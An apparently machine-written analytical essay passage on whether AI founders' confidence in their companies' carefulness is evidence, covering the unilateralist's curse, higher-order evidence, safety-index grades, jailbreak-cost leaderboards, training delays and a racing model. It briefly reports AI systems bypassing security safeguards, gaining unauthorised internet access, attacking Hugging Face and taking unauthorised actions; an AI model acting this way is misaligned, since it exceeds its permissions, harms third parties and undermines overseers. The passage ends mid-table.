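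A founder's belief that their company is careful would be evidence against it if careless founders were more likely than careful ones to hold that belief. This is possible, since careful people look harder for faults and may find more reasons for doubt. Suppose 30 per cent of founders are careful, and 70 per cent of careful founders and 90 per cent of careless ones believe their companies are careful. Learning that a founder holds this belief would then lower the chance that the founder is careful from 30 per cent to 25.

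The evidence from other occupations is mixed. Badly prepared owners of small businesses were about as hopeful as well prepared ones, which suggests that their hopes were unreliable. Traders with stronger illusions of control tended to earn less, so their confidence may have been a sign of worse performance. Nobody has tested AI founders, so the safest assumption is that their confidence is not evidence either way.

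### Five companies and one first place

If the founders of five companies each believe that their own company is the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. An outsider who knows nothing else should give each founder a 20 per cent chance of being right, the same as before asking them. Because all five hold the belief, it has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and can't help anyone pick out the founder who is right.

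If five founders each believe their own company is the most careful, four of them are wrong, but this doesn't show which four. The same argument applies to the founder who is right. To justify putting her chance of being right well above 20 per cent, she needs evidence that the others lack. She wouldn't look for that evidence if she forgot that her competitors also chose to compete because they think they are good, an error called reference-group neglect. The argument doesn't show whether any company is careful enough for the danger, since all five could be, or none.

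The argument also has less force against founders' original claims. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's thought they would be more careful than OpenAI. Both could have been right if Anthropic was the most careful of the three and Google the least. The beliefs conflict only if OpenAI's leaders also think they are more careful than Anthropic, or if a founder moves from "more careful than the company I left" to "more careful than anyone who might lead the field". Founders who justify staying at the frontier need something close to the stronger claim, because they can't know in advance which rival would take their place.

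### The unilateralist's curse

Besides judging their own carefulness, founders have to judge whether to go ahead at all, and the most optimistic person has unusual power over that decision.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a project that affects everyone and that any one of several people could start alone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate how much good the project would do, and some will overestimate it. The project goes ahead if even one person judges it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains the winner's curse by pointing out that all the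 other bidders valued the item at less than the winner paid.

Suppose five groups each judge a project whose true value is −1, where anything below zero does more harm than good. Each group's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group goes ahead if its estimate comes out above zero, which takes an error of more than +1. That happens about 16 per cent of the time, so each group holds back 84 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

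1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58 per cent

With ten groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be 82 per cent. But the groups' estimates are quite informative when combined. Five groups would go ahead just over 1 per cent of the time if they acted on their average estimate, and about 3 per cent of the time if they took a majority vote.

The groups in this model are unselfish and no more prone to optimism than to pessimism, so the curse doesn't depend on the biases in the bias argument, though biases make it worse. If money and status raised every group's estimate by half a standard deviation, each would go ahead 31 per cent of the time, and at least one would do so 84 per cent of the time.

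### Whether founding a company fits the model

As the model requires, anyone with enough money and talent can start an AI company without asking the others. Other parts of the model fit AI companies less well.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the project is worth the same whoever carries it out, but the founders deny this. Larch's founder may agree that advanced AI is a bad project in most hands and still think it a good one in hers. She then has to estimate the project's value in her own hands, and she can still get that wrong. Among people who consider starting the careful company, those who most overrate their own care will be among the most likely to do it.

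If four companies are already building advanced AI, Larch's entry as the fifth also doesn't determine whether anyone builds it. The model therefore fits early founders better, and it fits steps no company has taken yet, such as letting AI systems design their successors without close human supervision.

The belief that a technology "is coming anyway" can be wrong, as one of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples shows. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which helped to start Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United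 States would use the bomb offensively. His reasoning in 1939 was not foolish, and it was very like the AI founders'.

The model also assumes that the groups' errors are independent, but AI founders have read many of the same authors, and several once worked at the same company. If five groups always made the same error, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall back to 16 per cent. But averaging their views would then be pointless, so agreement among founders who think alike is less reassuring than it looks.

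The curse applies in reverse to a joint slowdown, since one unwilling company can block it. Suppose a pause would do as much good as the project in the example would do harm, and five companies judge it independently, with random errors of the same size as in the example. Each would rightly support the pause 84 per cent of the time, but all five would support it only 42 per cent of the time. This is a reason for governments to set limits, and a reason not to treat one company's refusal as good evidence that a pause is a bad idea.

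### What a single founder could do about it

Bostrom and colleagues want people who could each start a project alone to be less willing to do so. One way is for each of them to imagine that all the others have considered the project and declined, and then ask whether it still seems worthwhile. In the paper's model, where good and bad projects are equally common, each of two people should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold is 1 standard deviation.

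If the five groups judging the harmful project had waited for an estimate of at least 1, at least one would have gone ahead 11 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent. This caution would have sacrificed surprisingly little, because if the project had been worth +1, at least one group would still have started it 97 per cent of the time.

People who can talk to each other could vote on whether to go ahead with a project. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea, so a vote among those who have the means is biased towards enthusiasts. This problem applies strongly to AI. If the frontier AI companies voted on whether to keep building, nobody who had thought the work too dangerous to start would have a say.

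The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues concede, is that much recognised progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past other pressures, such as deference to authority, held people back so strongly that the unilateralist's curse may have been a useful corrective. AI companies don't seem to face comparable restraint, since their investors mostly push them to go faster.

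### The boldest builder

Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the winner's curse to frontier AI companies, arguing that the competitor willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is also likely to underestimate the risks most. Companies quickly learn how dangerous their work is when accidents are frequent, but when catastrophes are rare, they learn nothing from them until it is too late. He adds that venture capital rewards long shots with rapid growth, that tech founders are famously optimistic, and that the industry has had little time to learn from its mistakes. Insurers, by contrast, price risks repeatedly and lose money when they are too optimistic. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in concluding that AI developers need insurers, though he says his employer did not fund the research.

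His remark about founders' psychology is the weaker part, because researchers disagree on whether entrepreneurs are more overconfident than managers. Lowell Busenitz and Jay Barney found in 1997 that they were, by a wide margin, while Koudstaal and colleagues found no difference. The winner's curse applies either way. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the most optimistic of five unbiased groups overestimates a project's value by about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

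But companies also differ in how safe they are, not only in how badly their founders misjudge them. Suppose the true differences in safety among five companies are as large as the errors their founders make in judging them. The founder who gives the highest estimate will then be running a safer company than average, but its advantage will be only about half as large as she thinks.

A founder may also be bold without a low estimate of the risk. One who expects a 10 per cent chance of disaster and accepts it is as bold as one who expects 1 per cent and would never accept 10. The curse describes only the second founder, and better information about the danger would not slow the first.

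### Beliefs with a suspect source

The advice above is for outsiders. Philosophers disagree about what believers themselves should do when they learn that one of their beliefs may come from a bias.

In *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, Elga (2003) describes reading the psychological research and accepting that he probably overrated himself, but finding that his opinion of himself didn't change. This troubled him because he had criticised a friend for doing much the same with astrology. She accepted that studies counted strongly against it but kept believing in it because it made her happy. Elga holds that people shouldn't have beliefs that go against what they reasonably think their evidence supports.

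A founder could try any of the three excuses Elga considers for not adjusting to evidence that people overrate themselves. The first is that the research is merely statistical and so isn't evidence about any particular person. Elga answers with a pilot who hears in mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high. The pilot should lower his estimate of his altitude, even though nobody has tested his own altimeter. The second excuse is that people only seem to overrate themselves because each uses different criteria, but people also overestimate things with fixed criteria, such as how quickly they will recover from an illness. The third is that the research was done on other sorts of people. Elga replies that psychologists have found the same thing among managers and professors, and that there is every reason to expect it among philosophers.

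Elga thinks he has two sets of beliefs about himself, a corrected one for when he reflects and an inflated one that returns as soon as he gives a lecture or plays basketball. A founder might likewise write a humble essay in the morning and trust her instincts at a release meeting in the afternoon. If so, she should decide in the morning what would stop a release, and the meeting should be bound by that decision.

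The altimeter comparison makes the correction look simpler than it is. The pilot knows which way the instrument errs, but a founder may err in both directions, because her job is hard and people doing hard things tend to overrate their performance and underrate their rank. On that evidence, she should be readier to lower her estimate of her company's safety than her estimate of how it compares with its rivals. The research has also grown more complicated since 2003, and some findings Elga relied on, such as the accuracy of depressed people's self-assessments, have not held up well.

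In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White gives a reason for caution about discrediting a belief by pointing to its cause. He separates the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. His memory that Tom's baby is named Owen, for example, both causes and justifies his belief that the baby is a boy. Other causes explain a belief without justifying it. White doubts that pointing out such a cause refutes the belief, though people often say "you just believe that because..." as if it did. The cause matters if it gives the believer a reason to think that they have gone wrong, as disagreement among equally capable people might. Elga also rejects the view that an irrelevant cause should always lower one's confidence, as Schechter notes in a reply to him.

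A critic can be right that Larch's founder believes in the company because she founded it, but she can also believe in it because she has watched it cancel dangerous work. The critic needs to show that the founder would believe much the same if Larch had not cancelled that work. Research on bias makes this more likely but doesn't establish it.

### A reason to get a second opinion

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) explains why learning that your own judgement may be faulty is an unusual kind of evidence. A junior doctor diagnoses a patient, and a nurse then points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's disease, but he should still be less sure of the diagnosis until he has checked it.

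In another example, someone solves an easy logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling perfectly clear-headed. The other 20 per cent are immune. Christensen argues that even an immune person who solved the puzzle correctly should lose confidence. They can't conclude that they are immune because their answer is plainly right, since people affected by the drug reason the same way. They have to set aside their original reasons, at least partly, even though those reasons are good.

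Someone who solves a puzzle and then learns that her coffee contained a drug that impairs reasoning should become less sure of her answer, even if it is right. A friend who solved the same puzzle without drinking the coffee can keep trusting hers. If evidence of founders' bias works in the same way, it should make a founder less sure that her company is careful, even if it is. It need not make an auditor less confident if he has no stake in the company and has inspected the tests himself. The auditor's favourable verdict can therefore deserve more trust than the founder's, although the founder knows the company better.

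The bias in people's views of themselves is much milder than the effect of Christensen's drug, so a founder shouldn't disregard her own opinion entirely. But Christensen adds that someone who had taken the drug would be wrong to prescribe a dose she had worked out for a critically ill patient without asking somebody else to confirm it. The more harm a mistake would cause, the more a founder needs a second opinion, even if she is probably right.

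Larch's founder can't provide independent evidence of her own carefulness. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* gives the example of doing a sum in his head and getting 43. Noticing that he got 43 gives him no further reason to believe the answer, but hearing that a reliable friend got 43 does. Christensen defends a principle called Independence, under which people should not rely on the reasoning behind their own view when deciding how much weight to give someone who disagrees. Under this principle, the founder should not dismiss a rival's claim to be the most careful by arguing that Larch is more careful.

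Christensen, in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, gives an example of a disagreement one may dismiss. A listener at a school music contest is sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man in the next seat disagrees, but he turns out to be Aksel's father, and parents overrate their children, so the listener need hardly change his mind. Every founder who ranks the AI companies is in the father's position. Each has a good reason to discount the others' rankings, and the same reason applies equally to her own.

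Thomas Kelly has objected that Independence discards evidence. Suppose one person judges the evidence correctly and gives a claim a 20 per cent chance, an equally respected colleague misjudges it and says 80, and both then move to 50. It seems wrong to treat them as equally reasonable when only one judged the evidence correctly. Christensen agrees that they are not equally reasonable, since someone who responds properly to a colleague's disagreement may still have mishandled everything else. On this view, a careful founder and a careless one should both move towards a colleague who disagrees, but the careless one also had other reasons to change her mind. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to the principle and then defends a revised version. Justin (2025), in *More hope for conciliationism*, reports a largely negative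 reception for the view that disagreement should greatly lower one's confidence.

### What only the founder knows

The best objection to discounting a founder's belief is that she may have evidence outsiders lack. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey illustrates the general point with an example that Christensen discusses. Someone who has eaten at a restaurant for years is certain that it is on Michigan Avenue, but a friend who knows it equally well says it is on State Street. One of them must be badly confused or joking. Each knows first-hand that they themselves are sober and sincere, but not whether the friend is, so it can be reasonable for the first person to conclude that the friend has gone wrong.

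Christensen thinks this kind of private knowledge loses most of its force in a dispute between groups, because someone who can vouch for their own sobriety can't vouch for their allies'. It is also of limited use to a founder, since knowing she is sincere lets her answer a critic who calls her carefulness a marketing story, but not one who thinks she is sincerely mistaken.

A founder's private knowledge of what the company has done is stronger evidence than her opinion. Suppose Larch once gave up a profitable release because of a danger that it couldn't describe in public without helping criminals. Using the invented figures from before, the founder, who knows this, may reasonably put the chance that Larch is careful at about 77 per cent, while an outsider who has heard only her opinion stays at 34 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, so the founder shouldn't resent the outsider's doubts,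 and the outsider shouldn't assume that she has no evidence for her confidence.

Larch's founder still has reasons to question her private evidence. Her rivals may have made similar sacrifices in secret, in which case hers is little evidence that Larch is more careful than they are. She is also relying on her own judgment of how large the sacrifice was and whether a careless company would have made it. And outsiders can't give her credit for hinting at secret sacrifices, since a careless founder could drop the same hint.

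The founder could let an auditor bound to secrecy examine the records of the abandoned release and publish a verdict without the details. The outsider could then count abandoning the release as a costly action. If she refuses an inspection that would cost Larch little and endanger nobody, the outsider has some reason to suspect that the records would not impress an auditor.

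## How careful the companies have been

Outsiders can see how independent assessors rate the companies and what the companies have given up for safety, though not what a founder knows privately. A high rank supports the claim that a company is more careful than its rivals. It is much weaker evidence that the company is careful enough, because the most careful company in a careless industry may still fall short.

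### Which companies come out ahead

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all AI. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from published material, news reports and a questionnaire it sent them. Seven specialists in AI and its governance then graded each company in six areas, which together covered 37 indicators. They graded against a fixed standard, but each chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall results and three of the six areas.

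| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
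| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Anthropic led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is just short of a B- (2.7) and OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of a C+ (2.3), so OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C since the previous edition may reflect a very small change. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 0.38, roughly one step on the grading scale. The institute keeps the individual marks confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether all seven graders put Anthropic first.

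The graders worked mostly from what companies disclose, such as policies, test reports and arrangements for whistleblowers, and these don't establish whether the precautions work. A careful company that publishes little would score badly. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence was not among the nine companies graded, so the index provides no evidence about its founders' claim.

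The panel is unlikely to have favoured Anthropic out of friendship. One grader, David Krueger, later signed a public statement that Anthropic is not a safe company, as did the institute's chair and its president. Another grader, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode, where Nathan Calvin, one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, works. But the graders share Anthropic's view that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A panel that thought this fear exaggerated, as Mistral's leaders seem to, might have chosen different indicators.

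FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested some of the precautions. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably bypass the safeguards of four models and get help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, and FAR.AI estimated that bypassing either model's safeguards would cost more than $14,000. Bypassing them cost less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5.

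FAR.AI warns that withstanding its attacks doesn't make a model secure, and that a skilled attacker would probably do better than its estimates suggest. The comparison also covers only misuse by outsiders, not whether a company could control its own AI or prevent theft of its weights. The index's graders put Google DeepMind close to OpenAI and far above xAI, but in FAR.AI's test Google's model did much worse than OpenAI's and only somewhat better than xAI's. A company's published policies can evidently be much better than its safeguards, at least for one model in one month.

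Other scoreboards are narrower still. In June and July, the security company F5 scored Anthropic's best models above 93, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 78 and an Alibaba model reached 81 (*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, 2026). F5 has products to sell, and OpenAI's newer model did as well as Anthropic's in FAR.AI's test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The index is a sensible measure of a product, but we can learn little from it about how a company behaves when a delay would cost it money.

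These results support some founding claims better than others. Anthropic's founders meant to be more careful than OpenAI, and the company has a modest lead over OpenAI on the index and ties with it on safeguards. OpenAI's founders meant to do better than Google, and OpenAI is ahead on both. Musk expected xAI to build a safer AI than its rivals, but the graders gave xAI a failing grade, and its model was the easiest of the four to misuse.

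### Whether the best is good enough

Existential safety, which concerns the most extreme dangers, was the industry's worst area. The institute wrote in its summary that no company did better than C-, though the highest grade in its own table is D+. Panellists called the companies' efforts so far "entirely inadequate". They also doubted two favourite methods, studying a model's insides and monitoring its written reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

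Anthropic's own documents are harder to dismiss than poor grades from people who work on catastrophic risk. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors were dangerous in that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. In November Amodei gave much the same reason for delaying the next generation of models, saying they needed better alignment and security than the company then had.

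Outsiders have examined the first half of that position. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR saw material that the public did not, and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true. In October, Mowshowitz summarized METR's view of a risk report as critical of the method but in agreement that the risk was low.

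OpenAI's assurances have had even less outside support. Britain's AI Security Institute could not run the tests it needed to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards before its release, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. The article adds that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since no company has to act on what the testers tell it.

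The Future of Life Institute also asked who inside each company could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute's panel could not work out which body, if any, could halt a release at Google DeepMind without the executives' agreement, and it saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. OceanGate's founder also had nobody who could overrule him, though some of these executives may well use their power wisely.

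A company can also follow its own rules and still fall short of other people's. The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its AI and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war there. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, puts the number of girls killed at about 120. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even using it for such a strike would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

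### What the companies have given up

Calvin's October list of Anthropic's inconsistencies had nine items. Some were investments, such as a team to design its own chips, $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Others concerned policy and public statements. Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly safety measures also has nine items. Mowshowitz grants that these measures had real costs and sees no sinister scheme behind any of them, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of the decisions, so a careless company might have made the same ones.

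The best evidence that the companies have been careful is the delay to Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not sell them generally until June, when it had stronger protection against their use for hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners in cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, Anthropic had about eight months in which nobody in China could match it at this, and for half of them it kept the model off the general market. A careless company might have held back a model for a while because computing power was scarce or because exclusivity is good publicity, but probably not for that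 long with rivals so close.

Amodei also mentions very strict safeguards against biological weapons. He says biologists joke about them and competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. FAR.AI's test is independent evidence that the safeguards are strong. But OpenAI's model did just as well, so on this point the evidence favors both companies over Google and xAI, but not Anthropic over OpenAI.

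The political items are harder to judge. Amodei says Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic also supports limits on exporting advanced chips and refuses to sell to firms under Chinese control. Refusing customers costs money, but restricting chips also holds back competitors, so a company that cared only about winning might support that too. The list also includes a clash with the US Department of War and a gift of 5 per cent of stock to a public benefit fund. The gift could be worth tens of billions of dollars and is good evidence of generosity, but generosity is a different virtue from care in building AI. The last two items are an essay on policy and the long reports Anthropic publishes on risks and models. A company could write the essay while giving up almost nothing,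 but critics draw much of their material from the reports.

Since September, Anthropic has also let outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access much like an employee's and would publish its findings. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. In a separate partnership, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation from inside AI companies (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). That is a small sacrifice next to the more than $81 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares in November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Anthropic gives up more by letting outsiders watch how it makes decisions, which a company with much to hide would be reluctant to allow.

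The arrangement closely resembles the auditor bound to secrecy whom Larch's founder could have invited in, and it has already shown one weakness. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same one. The arrangement is still better than a press release because METR could describe what was missing in a table of its own, so readers no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone, though they do have to trust METR.

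StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The best objection, raised in the comments, is that Anthropic may have recently finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay slowed it little. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. That is plausible, though employees who leave or leak face personal consequences, and they might not think a delay that was partly real and partly convenient was worth exposing.

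OpenAI has also delayed training. It did so in September for its most powerful models, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. If that is true, Anthropic's delay is better evidence of carefulness than OpenAI's, because even a careless company might stop right after such an incident. But a company that stops after an incident is still more careful than one that carries on. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind has announced a comparable delay, although either might have made one quietly.

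Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Two weeks is short, but the rule limits what the company does in private with its best model, where outsiders have the least influence and a careless company would gain most by hurrying.

In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which Zarkesh praised as a sign of good faith. Competitors can use these figures to judge how good OpenAI's training is, and the figures would also help anyone who wanted to check whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace. It is hard to tell from outside how much OpenAI gave up by publishing them, since competitors can already test the models it sells, and a company with impressive figures has a reason to show them anyway. A careless company might well have done the same, so publishing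 the figures is weaker evidence of care than a delay.

### Weakened promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Until February 2026 the policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not good enough, whatever its rivals did, but Version 3 removed that commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the company's argument that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed ahead. He objects that nothing in the policy now requires a dangerous model to be stopped before release. He also fears that a company that doesn't prepare for a pause will lose the ability to pause.

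The company uses the relative claim to excuse falling short on the absolute one. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post makes the same argument with numbers. If Anthropic thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well when it builds the AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet, even though 20 per cent is a terrible chance of disaster. The arithmetic is correct, but the 80 and the 60 are founders' estimates of their own care and their rivals', and the research on bias gives us reason to check such estimates.

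Dropping the commitment also deprived outsiders of useful evidence, because a careless company would be unlikely to promise to stop regardless of the competition. But nine months after Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, it delayed its next model when no rule required it to. This is some evidence that the company meant what it said about needing flexibility. However, the delay was short, and the company chose its timing and length.

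The institute's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Panellists called this "moving goalposts". Counting only broken promises favours companies that promised little. Mistral and DeepSeek have failing grades for safety frameworks, but they had published no framework that they could weaken. A critic should therefore also count the promises each company made.

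Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to set up a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally, and that it had sent Congress a draft bill that would override much state law on AI. Amodei defended the framework and the new scaling policy as necessary flexibility, but conceded that the company could have handled the bill better. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team explains that the draft put ideas the company had long advocated into legal language for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Either the company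 had changed its mind or it had not meant the draft as people read it, and in both cases outside criticism seems to have helped.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and has quietly weakened its pledges, lobbied for rules that suit it and used its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the centre added that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting the same ability to investors as an advantage. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including AI researchers, three Fields medallists, novelists, a co-founder of xAI and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

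Such a varied list of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread. It is weaker evidence about how careful the company is, because most signatories have no special knowledge of its precautions, and some compete with it or dislike its politics. The charges that can be checked are mostly correct. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it lobbies, and it is pursuing self-improving AI. The verdict is absolute rather than comparative, so someone could sign it while thinking Anthropic is the most careful company in the industry. The organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to hold a company to its word, but it also means that a less careful company with a worse reputation escaped criticism.

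### Incidents and who reports them

OpenAI's worst known incident of 2026 is its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also took actions nobody had authorised. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models were being tested without their normal safeguards against hacking, and that in one case an outside contractor had set up the test environment wrongly.

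Anthropic paused some training and set its pretraining researchers to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped building new features, and about 150 of their engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting set security criteria. According to Fortune (2026), the transfers had begun in April, and the company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted all the companies to slow down predictably, in ways outsiders could verify, and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

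Anthropic's first account of its incidents was too favourable to itself. In a letter to Congress, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and it later walked the letter back. Misconfiguration was certainly part of the cause, but the company explained its model's behaviour in the way that reflected best on the model. A cautious engineer would have wanted to know why a wrongly configured test led the model to attack anybody.

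OpenAI's disclosed incidents look worse than Anthropic's. This is moderate evidence for Anthropic's claim about its relative carefulness, provided both companies looked equally hard for incidents and reported them equally fully, since openness can make a company look worse. xAI and the Chinese companies may have had as many incidents as OpenAI, or none. The index has the opposite bias because its graders reward disclosure, while newspaper coverage of the same disclosures hurts a company's reputation. A proper comparison would require every company to file incident reports under the same rules, with somebody checking for omissions.

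### Whether a careful entrant makes the race safer

Even if Anthropic is the most careful of the leading companies, its founding argument also requires that its presence lower the total risk. The best-known formal treatment of that question, *Racing to the Precipice*, is discouraging. The paper, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013, is a mathematical model of companies racing to build a powerful AI.

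Each company has an ability c and chooses its precautions s, a number between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a company down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A company scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a company minds a rival's victory.

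Suppose that all the companies know one another's abilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the runner-up can overtake it only by taking slightly less than s − Δ. That would give the runner-up a score of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. So it stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

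A leader that wants to stay ahead takes exactly that much care. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its precautions are 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the runner-up minded losing only half as much, the leader could take precautions of 0.4, and the chance would fall to 60 per cent. In this model, the distrust that Zarkesh describes inside Anthropic is therefore dangerous even if it never leads to a careless decision there, because it forces whichever company is ahead to take fewer precautions.

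When more companies compete, the gap in ability between the best two is usually smaller. If abilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages one fifth among four companies and one sixth among five. With an enmity of 1, a fifth company raises the average chance of disaster from 80 to 83 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also grows when companies know more about one another's abilities. OpenAI's published losses could add to the danger in this way, but they could also make a slowdown easier to check.

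The companies in this model differ in ability but not in conscience, which is what founders like Anthropic's claim to bring. To add this difference, suppose that Larch, the imaginary careful company, has a single rival with an enmity of 1, that one of the two is ahead by 0.2, and that Larch either does whatever it takes to win or refuses to let its precautions fall below 0.9.

| Larch's position | What Larch does | Who wins | Winner's precautions | Chance of disaster |
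|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.2 | Whatever it takes to win | Larch | 0.2 | 80% |
| Ahead by 0.2 | Keeps precautions at 0.9 | The rival | Just under 0.7 | About 30% |
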